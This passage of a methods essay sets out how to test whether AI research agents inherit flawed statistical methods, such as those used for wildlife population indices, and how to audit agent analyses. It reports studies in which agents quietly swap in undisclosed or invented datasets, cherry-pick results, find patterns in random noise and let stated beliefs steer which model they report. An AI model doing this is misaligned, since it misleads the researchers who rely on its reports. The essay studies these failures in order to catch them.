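A customary method is hard to tell apart from an obvious one, because methods often become customary by being obvious. Arbitrary details can help show where an agent got its method. If an agent uses the Living Planet Index's 1% constant and tenfold yearly cap without being prompted, it very probably learned them from descriptions of that index. An agent that adds 1 instead could have learned to do so in almost any field or worked it out for itself.

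Coding mistakes are easier to recognise because they should be about as common under any label and rarely all shift the result in the same direction. Nobody appears to have run the comparisons proposed below on biodiversity data, although researchers in other fields have tried similar ones.

### Wildlife counts or warehouse stock

The tester gives some agents a file of wildlife counts and others the same numbers presented as warehouse stock. Species become products, sites become warehouses and surveys become stocktakes. The warehouse version has to keep everything that affects the right answer, including the survey log. Without the log, an analyst could reasonably treat zeros differently in the two files, because a zero in the warehouse file probably means that the product sold out, while a zero in the wildlife file may mean that observers missed the animals.

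Suppose no population in the file has changed, and agents wrongly report a decline in 18 of 30 wildlife runs and 9 of 30 warehouse runs. These figures are invented. The error rates are 60% and 30%, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4/30 + 0.3 × 0.7/30) = 0.122.

The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 54. If the tester changed only the labels, this would be fairly good evidence that wildlife labels make the error more common. The size of the effect would still be very uncertain, since a 6-point effect would hardly matter and a 54-point effect would account for most of the errors. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side would take about 170 runs per label.

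The result would not show that half of the errors were inherited. Wildlife labels could lead an agent to recall a headline or to use a method common among ecologists, and the warehouse labels would remove both prompts. The nine warehouse errors might also be inherited, because analysts in many fields add constants to zeros. Even if there were 18 errors under each label, that would rule out only a large effect, because the interval would run from about −25 to +25 points.

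The closest published experiment comes from cell biology. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, such as which gene identifies a type of cell. The researchers also made two altered versions of the data for each question, one without the relevant evidence and one in which the evidence supported a different answer. Three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. In only 41% of their runs, the models answered correctly with the original data, changed or qualified their answer when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it supported a different answer. In one run, the agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the file but still chose it as the answer.

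Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs in which the agents followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently do the analysis, but the familiar names had often kept them from acting on the results. Zhang and Li acknowledge that hiding the names also removes other cues. A scientist might be right to distrust a file that contradicts well-known biology, but in most of the runs where the agents kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

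The effect could be weaker for wildlife trends, because an agent writing its own report doesn't have to pick from a list. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", agents chose the old answer less than half as often on data without the evidence. The option did not help when the evidence was reversed.

Meaningless codes can also make a task harder. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), models were substantially worse at working out 26 scientific equations when the variables had names like A, B and C, so warehouse stock is a better disguise. A third version of the file could use something that most people expect to grow, such as the number of working solar panels per district. If expectations are causing the errors, the agent should then report fewer false declines and perhaps some false growth. False growth would not be expected if the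 agent just finds warehouse data easier to analyse than wildlife data.

Psychologists have tested people with relabelled data. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kahan and colleagues asked participants to interpret data from a fictional study, presented either as a test of a skin cream or as a study of gun control's effect on crime. People who are good with numbers may find it easier to explain away an unwelcome result. More capable models may not be safer either. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate model in Zhang and Li's experiment but responded properly to both changes most often, in 56% of runs compared with 35% for Opus 5.5. Part of its lead came from changing its answers without saying that evidence was missing.

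### Data that contradict what a model has learned

An agent may get unfamiliar data wrong for reasons other than relying on what it already knows. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models to infer physical laws, some from textbooks and others altered versions of them, from simulated measurements. With four measurements chosen in advance, GPT-6 Astra recovered the exact formula in 67% of runs on textbook laws and in none on altered ones. The researchers suggest that familiar knowledge may keep models from accepting an altered law.

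Another part of their experiment suggests a different explanation. When GPT-6 Astra received a formula containing both versions and only had to work out which applied, it succeeded in 82% of runs on textbook laws and 88% on altered ones. It accepted unfamiliar laws once someone had written them down, so its main difficulty was probably finding them. An agent may likewise use a simple trend model on wildlife counts because it didn't think of a better one.

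Sometimes the agent finds the better answer and discards it. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to infer how drag depends on speed in a simulated world where the true exponent was 1.6. The agent's fit gave about 1.54, but it reported the familiar exponent of 1 because that was simpler. The experiment was unfinished, with only two graded runs on familiar laws, so Chauhan claims no general effect.

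Other studies disagree about whether models rely too much on prior expectations or on new data. In *The CRISTAL Method* (2026), GPT-4o, a much older model, had to learn from examples which assets were "high growth" and which were "time-bombs". Its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers swapped the two labels. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) instead found that models overreacted to new data and gave too little weight to what they already knew. A tester therefore can't assume that an agent will favour its expectations about wildlife over the numbers in the file.

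### Reversing the years

Reversing the order of the years shows whether an error comes from a biased calculation or a fixed expectation. The tester swaps the first year with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, then sorts the rows again and adjusts the survey log to match. In the file of 200 unchanged populations, ten false zeros in the final survey lowered the index by 21%, to 0.794 of its starting value. After the reversal, the zeros are in the first survey, and the same method produces an increase of 26%, because 1/0.794 is about 1.26.

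| Source of the error | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| A constant added to late zeros, when nothing changed | −21% | +26% |
| Adding 1 to values in mixed units, when every series halved | −29% instead of −50% | +41% instead of +100% |
| Ignoring the correlation between trends | An interval that is too narrow | The mirror image, equally narrow |
| Averaging yearly percentage changes in the series 20, 10, 20 | +25% | +25% |
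| A remembered conclusion | "Decline" | "Decline" |

An agent that reports a decline in the original file and an increase in the reversed one is basing its conclusion on its calculations, even if its method is biased. An agent that calculates an increase but still reports a decline is probably relying on what it expected to find. The tester has to check the calculation as well as the conclusion, because a few faulty methods give the same sign in both orders. For example, the yearly changes in the series 20, 10, 20 are −50% and +100%, which average +25% in either direction.

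Combining the reversal with the change of labels gives a stronger test. If the agent is repeating a remembered conclusion about wildlife, it should report "decline" in both orders under the wildlife labels, but in neither order, or only by chance, under the warehouse labels. A bias in the method should change sign when the order is reversed, under both sets of labels.

The closest experiment in ecology altered the dates and places of real wildlife sightings. Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026), in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, took 800 records of eight species from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post their observations, and reversed five well-known patterns. For example, they moved 70% of the fungi sightings to spring, although fungi normally fruit in autumn. Their agent still proposed hypotheses from general knowledge, but it could accept only those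 that a statistical test supported in two separate parts of the data. The findings it accepted matched the altered records.

That rule guards against remembered conclusions much better than against faulty methods. If an agent mishandles zeros and both parts of the data contain them, the same false decline will pass the test in both parts. The rule also applies to each hypothesis separately, so an agent could still draw an overall conclusion that doesn't follow from its sound findings.

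### Supplying the flawed paper and its critique

To test whether a source causes the error, the tester turns off web access and varies the documents in the folder. Some agents receive the flawed paper, some its critique, some both and some neither. Those that receive neither should get an unrelated paper of similar length, so that extra reading alone can't explain a difference.

| Documents supplied | If the error comes from the paper | If the agent makes the error anyway |
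|---|---|---|
| Neither | Few errors | Many errors |
| Flawed paper | Many errors | Many errors |
| Critique | Few errors | Fewer errors, if the agent understands the critique |
| Both | Depends on which document the agent trusts | As with the critique alone |

If an agent makes fewer errors after reading the critique, this shows that it can apply a correction, but not that it inherited the mistake. The critique would also help an agent that had made the mistake independently.

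Thirty runs in each group would be enough to show whether the flawed paper has a large effect, but too few to show whether the critique cancels it. Testing the critique means estimating the difference between two differences. With error rates near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 36 percentage points either side of that estimate, and halving it would take 120 runs per group.

The agent could copy either the paper's conclusion or its method. To tell which, the tester can write a version of the paper that uses the flawed method but reports an increase. On the file with ten false zeros, an agent that copies the method will calculate a 21% decline, and one that copies the conclusion will report an increase.

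A single misleading document can greatly reduce an agent's accuracy. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave agents 100 invented research questions, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all of its March shipments on time. The agents could find each answer by combining several records. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that stated a false answer. Accuracy fell from 96% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 82% to 16% for GPT-5.4 and from 89% to 1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, although all the correct records were still available. Agents often retrieved those records but followed the false document anyway. Telling the agents to verify the answer reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

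An agent could take a similar shortcut by quoting a published headline about wildlife instead of analysing thousands of counts. But the agents in *DRNOISE* only searched documents, and an agent that has calculated a trend itself may be harder to mislead.

### Refuted papers that models still use

Experiments with retracted papers indicate how well corrections reach a model. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed articles, all retracted at least eight months before the models' training data ended. Without web access, the models identified only 12% to 18% of them as retracted. They wrongly labelled only about 0.1% of sound articles as retracted, so they had learned something about the retractions. Thelwall suggests that a model may store the news of a retraction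 but be unable to connect it easily to the article.

An agent could likewise have read the critique of the Living Planet Index and still fail to use it when given a file of counts. Corrections to biodiversity data may be even harder to learn, because most appear as comments and replies without a retraction. These models were fairly small, though, and a current agent may do better.

Asking a model to look for mistakes does not show whether it can identify them. When Thelwall asked the same models whether published articles contained "clear errors", they answered yes for 58% to 100% of the articles in each journal. A model that reports errors in nearly every article will also report them in the flawed wildlife paper, whether or not it has found the actual flaw.

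Models also use retracted findings in their answers. *AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three chatbots 93 questions, each based on a retracted stem-cell paper. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so its better recall of the literature may have led it to repeat more retracted results. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, none of nine free tools handled retracted papers consistently, and the best, ChatGPT 5, handled 8 of 15 correctly.

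Web access can help an agent detect a retraction. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay tested a range of literature tools on one well-publicised retracted paper. Several tools that searched the web flagged the retraction, while some specialised academic tools summarised the paper without mentioning it.

All of these experiments concern conclusions, and none tested whether a model keeps using a paper's statistical method after critics have refuted it. That question matters more for data that nobody has analysed before.

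### A literature short of null results

Even a literature without a single retraction can mislead a model if failed experiments go unpublished. Chauhan also wrote a position paper on this problem, and Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, defines the "null result gap" as

Δ = (share of published hypotheses presented as successful) − (share that are true or replicate).

In psychology, Chauhan takes the first share as 92% and the second as 36%, the replication rate in a project that repeated 100 studies. This gives a gap of 0.56, compared with about 0.60 for drug discovery and about 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan describes all three as order-of-magnitude estimates. They probably overstate the problem somewhat, because a replication can fail even when the original finding is true.

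Chauhan argues that AI systems widen the gap when they retrieve papers, write about them and judge the results. Chauhan assigns these three stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is an "amplification index" of 2.18. More cautious values of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1 give 1.52.

Nobody measured these multipliers in a working system. Chauhan chose them by drawing on studies of other things, including language models' tendency to prefer whichever of two answers comes first, which has no obvious connection with a preference for positive findings. By definition, no multiplier can be below 1, so the model can't represent a system that corrects the literature's bias. Chauhan also uses the index inconsistently, sometimes multiplying 2.18 by the gap in psychology to get 1.22, although the gap is a difference between two shares and can't exceed 1. The index is a reasonable argument for measuring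 each stage but not evidence that amplification occurs.

The paper's main example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A large replication found little support for the theory. Chauhan points out that a system retrieving only the earlier papers could propose new treatments based on it without fabricating anything. This is a thought experiment, and the supply-and-withhold design could test it directly.

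The paper gives no estimate for ecology. Publishing every null result would not correct the errors in the wildlife disputes, because journals could still accept analyses that treat neighbouring sites as independent.

### Patterns in pure noise

Agents can make errors even when there is no published conclusion for them to recall. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski simulated random data for 100 people, covering five demographic characteristics and six behaviours. He gave the file to Claude Code and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. Claude Code reported that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). When he asked whether the analysis was robust, the agent corrected for the roughly 25 tests it had run, which raised the p-value to 0.475, and withdrew the finding. In 25 independent tests of random noise, the chance of at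 least one p-value below 0.05 is 72%.

A new session with the same file produced different patterns, each with an explanation. One was that women supposedly had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001), perhaps because men undercounted theirs. Multiple testing alone doesn't easily explain this result, since it would have survived the first session's correction. The strongest pattern reported in the first session was much weaker, so either that session never included a comparison of men with women, or there was a mistake in one of the sessions.

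The agent couldn't have remembered a conclusion about people who didn't exist, and its account changed between sessions. A better explanation for the error is a habit of searching for patterns without correcting for the number of tests. The agent may have learned this habit from human researchers, who share it, but the request for interesting patterns also encouraged it to find some. Two sessions aren't enough to distinguish between these causes.

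A file of random counts would be a useful addition to the wildlife test. About half of the false trends an agent finds in it should be increases. Fifteen or more declines among 20 independent false findings would be unlikely by chance (two-sided p = 0.04). If that excess disappeared under the warehouse labels, the result would suggest that the agent expects wildlife to decline.

### Changing the training itself

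Relabelling, reversal and supplied documents do not change the model's training, so they can only suggest that training caused an error. Researchers could test this directly by further training one copy of an open model on papers that use the flawed method, and another copy on papers about the same species that use a sound one. Both copies would then analyse the same files. If the first copy made more errors, this would show that such papers can cause the mistake, but not that they caused it in a commercial agent whose training data are secret.

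*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) examines the opposite approach, removing a claim that a model has already learned. In one example, the open model OLMo 3 7B still answers confidently from a claim that later research had invalidated. Training a model from scratch without the flawed papers would give a cleaner comparison but cost much more. Researchers would also have to find and remove every later article that repeats the same method.

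## Auditing a conclusion when the right answer is unknown

Suppose an agent analyses twenty years of volunteer counts from 300 bat roosts and reports that a country's bats are declining by 2% a year. Nobody has analysed these data before, so an auditor has no critique to consult and no answer key. The auditor can still check how the agent reached its conclusion. The audit proposed here has six steps:

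1. Restate the estimand.
2. Trace the data to their sources.
3. Read the code and the logs.
4. Rerun the code on simulated data with a known trend.
5. Vary the defensible choices.
6. Try to break the result.

The order saves work. If a tenth of the counts don't match the volunteers' forms, there is little point in testing how robust the 2% figure is.

### From the verdict back to the records

The auditor should work out the estimand from the code, because the wording of a report is often broader than the calculation behind it. If the code averages the proportional change across roosts, for example, the restated claim is that the 300 roosts that volunteers chose to count shrank by an average of 2% a year. The remaining steps test the restated claim.

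Next, the auditor compares a random sample of counts with the original forms, as Gaume did for the insect database. Counting the rows before and after each stage of cleaning also helps, because an agent can lose data without triggering an error message. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) compares neuroscience datasets that Claude Code and Codex converted, in three trials each, with versions that people had prepared. For one dataset of 236 sessions, two trials from each program kept the same share, about 70%. An auditor who compared the agents only with each other could have taken this agreement as a sign that 70% was right. The manual version may also contain errors, but the auditor can check the places where it differs from the agents' versions.

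### Reading the code and the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more than the finished paper. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that plan machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers. To rule out remembered answers, they invented a task in which the systems had to predict whether a string of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule. They then tested for four faults:

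| Fault | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | Offer 20 datasets without revealing their difficulty | Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four listed. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy ones when it could see earlier scores. |
| Data leakage | Flip labels at random, so that no honest method should exceed about 70% or 80% accuracy | Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes used a smaller or invented dataset without disclosing it. |
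| Misusing measures of success | Offer two equally good measures that disagree | Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which came first. The AI Scientist v2 often substituted its own. |
| Selecting results afterwards | Reverse the test scores of five candidate studies | The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores in 49% of trials, up from 0%. |

The last fault is the most relevant to wildlife trends. An agent commits much the same fault if it fits 50 models to the bat counts and reports the one with the clearest decline. Its report may describe only that model.

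For each fault, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. Some faults, including leakage and the misuse of measures, were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by editing existing projects. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as the auditor. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. With the added material, the share of faults it caught rose from 47% to 78%, and the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged fell from 44% to 30%.

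A false-alarm rate of 30% is still a serious problem when faults are uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 analyses contain a fault, this auditor would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. The test was also easier than a real audit because the instructions told the model which fault to look for. The model dates from 2025, and a current one would probably do better. The comparison between the two conditions is more useful than either score, and it is a strong reason to ask for the logs.

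Reports also leave out decisions that nobody is trying to hide. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) used language models to compare the code of 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones with their write-ups. All the analyses addressed the question about soccer referees and red cards that Bertran and colleagues had given their agents. About 7% to 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the write-up. That figure is uncertain, because using a different model to read the analyses roughly doubled it in one comparison.

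In the bat analysis, the auditor should look for dropped roosts, suppressed warnings and models that the agent fitted but didn't report. The log should also show whether the agent chose its main model before or after seeing the estimates.

### People and agents as auditors

The largest randomised comparison of auditors used models that are now very old. During 2024, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams (*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, 2026). Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social-science study, find coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and the AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the article, data or code themselves.

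| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The middle row is more worrying for an auditor than the 37%, which is only of historical interest. Researchers with an AI assistant found fewer than half as many major errors as researchers without one, perhaps because they relied on ChatGPT to notice problems that it missed. A better model would miss fewer problems, but people might also check its work less carefully, and only a new trial can show which effect is larger.

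More recent evidence suggests that AI auditors do much better when they run the code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, in which 936 agents spent twelve weeks writing studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewing one another's work. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, but the referees couldn't distinguish that from hiding it.

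One agent editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 they had called minor. The referees had judged by reading alone, which was a poor way to tell which criticisms would change the conclusion.

The agents were worse at interpreting results than at checking numbers. Of 552 abstracts reporting a null result, 68% presented it as proof that there was no effect. An AI auditor that made the same mistake would approve the claim "bat populations are stable" even when the interval around the estimated trend also allows a steep decline. Many of the agents also ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots.

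Having a different model audit the conclusion may help. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which a reviewer from another model family reruns each study from its records before the first agent revises the paper. All five runs of the system produced a paper whose results others can recompute. This shows that the arrangement is practical, but not how many errors the reviewer catches.

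A sensible way to divide the bat audit would be to have an agent from another provider rerun the code and turn each objection into a script, and have a person restate the estimand and judge whether the verdict follows from the numbers. Even this may take too long to do for every report. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, let groups of agents work on theoretical problems for a few weeks and estimate that fully reviewing the output would take months. An organisation with that much to review could audit every conclusion that affects a decision and a random sample of the rest.

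### Rerunning the code on simulated bats

For the fourth step, the auditor runs the agent's saved script on a simulated twin of the bat file. The auditor can base the simulated errors on the settled disputes and on what is known about bats. For example, bats sometimes abandon one roost for another. Volunteers usually start counting at occupied roosts and may not find the new one, so a colony that moved can appear to have died.

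The auditor could simulate one set of roosts in which colonies move but the number of bats stays constant, and another in which the number falls by 2% a year and no colony moves. If the script produces a decline of about 2% for both, its output can't distinguish movement from a real decline. The result depends on how often the simulated colonies move, so the auditor should try several rates and report how much movement would produce the whole decline.

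### Opposing conclusions that pass review

An analysis can pass all four steps and still be one of many that the agent could have reported. Miao and colleagues showed how far a prior belief can steer that choice. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating one side of a scientific debate, then told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models per round for ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. Twenty agents on each side of four questions produced 160 reports.

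Agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions. On immigration and support for the welfare state, the average gap between the two sides was 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures at random, which removed any real relationship.

The two sides obtained nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they decided what to try next. For example, two agents found a similar negative relationship in a simple model. The one with anti-immigration beliefs treated it as evidence, while the other suspected that differences between countries were distorting it and added more adjustments. Either response is reasonable, but each agent was stricter with the result it didn't like. The final choice among the 100 models then widened the gap.

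In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, stating a belief had little detectable effect. The agents there used different models and didn't have to fit 100 specifications and pick one. Fitting that many and choosing among them gives a belief many more chances to influence the result.

An AI reviewer from a different provider passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Three experts with doctoral-level training in statistics examined each of 40 reports, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%). These pass rates are weaker evidence of the original analyses' quality than they seem. Before the AI review, another agent had repaired the errors it found in the code. The reviewers also saw only a structured summary, about as detailed as a typical publication, and the experts often disagreed, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But reviewers of ordinary papers usually see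 no more than these reviewers did, so opposing conclusions could pass ordinary peer review as well.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run on the same data. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines new data. The m-value (short for "multiverse value") keeps the data fixed and imagines new analyses. If T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those without major errors, and t₀ is the reported result, then

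m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}.

The factor of two allows for extreme results in either direction, as in a two-sided p-value. If the reported analysis were a random draw, m would be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

Nobody can list every reasonable analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate m with the Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs and of one researcher with no stated belief. Several agents play each role and log every model they fit, including those they would not have reported. Reviewing agents remove the analyses with major errors, and the remaining results stand in for T. For the immigration question, 4,392 of more than 6,000 analyses remained, and the total cost was about $100.

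For the bats, suppose 20 agents each log ten acceptable analyses, and four of the 200 show a decline of at least 2% a year. Then m = 2 × 4/200 = 0.04, and the reported decline is among the most extreme results these agents could obtain from the data. If the agent had reported a decline of 0.8%, and 90 of the 200 analyses showed a decline at least that steep, m would be 0.90 and the result would be typical.

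The estimate of 0.04 would have a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.10 if the 200 analyses were independent, but analyses by the same agent tend to resemble one another. If all four steep declines came from a single agent, about 36% of random resamples of the 20 agents would leave that agent out and give an m of zero. Miao and colleagues therefore resample whole runs when they calculate the uncertainty.

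A small m-value doesn't prove that a result is wrong or that someone chose it dishonestly. Miao and colleagues compared 897 human analyses of the immigration data with their agents' analyses. Of the human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random choice, which they consider consistent with selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that no agent had tried, so some may look extreme only because the agents tried too narrow a range of analyses.

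### An error that every analysis shares

A large m-value can be just as misleading. In the file of 200 populations that never changed, failed surveys left ten false zeros at the end. Suppose 196 of 200 sampled analyses add a constant to the zeros and find declines of 11% to 29%, while the other four leave the zeros out and correctly find no change. A reported decline of 21% falls near the middle, so its m-value is close to 1. The correct answer has an m-value of 2 × 4/200 = 0.04, so anyone who used m to decide which result to trust would reject it.

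The review stage wouldn't prevent this if the reviewing agent also considered the constant normal. A larger sample wouldn't help either, because it would only estimate the same faulty distribution more precisely. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their reference set with a model from a second provider, the human analyses ranked in nearly the same order by m-value (a correlation of 0.93). A quirk of one provider is therefore less likely to explain the results, but both models may have learned the same customary methods.

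In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about ten years of trading in an American stock-market fund. The agents disagreed about many things, but all 150 chose to estimate change over time by fitting a straight-line trend. In an earlier study of similar hypotheses, 58% of human teams calculated relative changes instead. The agents' instructions specified an average change per year, which may explain part of this difference.

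After the agents received written reviews from other agents, 42% changed the measure they used, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same for every hypothesis. The researchers then showed the agents the five highest-rated reports, and the spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same type of measure. Much of this convergence was imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. An auditor should therefore collect the analyses before the agents see one another's work, and shouldn't treat later agreement as evidence.

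One possible safeguard is to first run every sampled script on simulated data that contains no decline, and discard the scripts that find one. In the example, this would remove the 196 faulty analyses. The check catches only errors that the auditor thought to simulate. If the counts are wrong, every analysis will have the same error, and only tracing the records can reveal it.

### Listing the choices before seeing the results

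Gao and Xiao concluded from their pilot that sampling more agents mostly turns up the same few choices. Their alternative divides the work among agents. One lists the possible choices for a published study. A second rejects the invalid ones and picks the significance test before anyone has seen an estimate. A third runs the selected combinations, and a fourth checks the code, so no agent checks its own work.

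They applied this to ten studies from a management journal, which gave 1,755 estimates at a median cost of $56 per study. The agents reproduced the original result in all ten, though the researchers had selected studies whose data and code made that possible. A conclusion "survived" in a given analysis if the effect had the published direction and was significant under the chosen test. Four of the studies show how differently this can turn out:

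| Study | Analyses | Published direction | Conclusion survived | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | The effect is real in direction but about half the published size |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | The published test treated related observations as independent |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | The result came from comparisons with groups already affected by the policy |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the surviving analyses also find an effect before the event that supposedly caused it |

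Study C contains an error much like the one in the wildlife data. The policy covered whole areas, but the original analysis calculated uncertainty at a finer level. When the agents recalculated it at the level at which the policy varied, the p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.150, although the estimated effect hardly changed.

Five of the ten published studies contain an assurance about their analysis that their own data don't support. An auditor should therefore rerun a report's robustness checks before relying on them.

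The survival rate depends heavily on which choices are on the list. When a model from another provider repeated the whole procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on only six of the ten studies. For one study, the second model never proposed an adjustment for existing trends that the first had applied in every analysis, and the conclusion survived in 46% of cases instead of 10%. A low rate can also reflect a small dataset, and Gao and Xiao don't know how often their method raises false alarms.

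Balaji and colleagues use a program that extracts the decisions from the code of finished analyses and groups those that answer the same question, so they don't need to start from a list. In the soccer analyses, it recovered at least 91% of the eleven decision points on a list that Bertran and colleagues had drawn up, but 60% of the most common decision points it found were not on that list. Some of these appeared in more than half of the analyses. The choice most closely associated with the verdict was how the analyst calculated standard errors, which also decides many wildlife trends.

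The researchers tested this method on only one question, and the rarer decision points changed when they rebuilt the map. The method can reveal a choice that a list left out, but only if at least one analyst made it. For the bats, the auditor could extract the choices from a sample of agents and add any missing ones from the wildlife disputes. Three treatments of zeros, three minimum series lengths, two ways of weighting roosts and two models of correlation between years would give 36 analyses. If the claim is about bats in general, none of these should treat all 300 roosts as independent.

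### Trying to break the result

The last step is to look for evidence against the conclusion. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* proposes that every observational claim made with an agent's help should come with the best available attempt to refute it. Authors would supply a package that runs the whole analysis, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute its main claim. Researchers have always known that they should test their claims this way, but each extra check used to take time that they could spend on the next paper. Agents can now run these checks almost as quickly as they produce the claims.

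The paper illustrates the danger with two agents that analysed the same American health survey. One had instructions to find a link between vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression, the other had instructions to find none, and both succeeded. The first estimated that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 units of vitamin D, with an interval from −0.068 to −0.023. The second reported its result per single unit, which converts to +0.005 points per 10 units, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.060.

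The second interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the two results conflict much less than the paper suggests. The second agent ran a less precise analysis and presented the result as a lack of association. An auditor who put both results on the same scale would have noticed this without running a new analysis.

An attempt to refute a claim is useful only if the claim could fail it. Study J is a good example, because an effect that appears before its supposed cause is strong evidence against the causal claim, even if many analyses find the effect significant. If the agent blamed the bats' decline on street lights installed in 2015, the auditor could check whether roosts near the lights were already declining faster than others before then.

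The auditor should choose the checks in advance. With enough checks, even a true claim will probably fail one by chance, much as Kucharski's agent found patterns in random data. An agent told to refute or support a result can nearly always find some evidence for its side. A failed check should therefore count for more if the auditor said beforehand that it would be decisive.

Reanalysing the same records can't replace new observations. The paper makes this point about POPPER, an existing agent system that designs a series of tests to refute a hypothesis but runs them all on stored data. According to the paper, agents with access to automated laboratories should eventually overcome this limitation. That may work for chemistry, but a laboratory can't repeat long-term field observations such as twenty years of bat counts.

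Fieldwork can still test some of the rival explanations. If colonies moved rather than died out, surveyors should find bats in buildings near the abandoned roosts. They should search around a random sample of roosts, including some that are still occupied, and decide beforehand how many bats would count against the reported decline. The auditor can also ask the agent to predict the next few years of counts before volunteers collect them. Neither test can recover what observers missed in 2005, and it may take several more summers of counts to distinguish a decline of 2% a year from no change.
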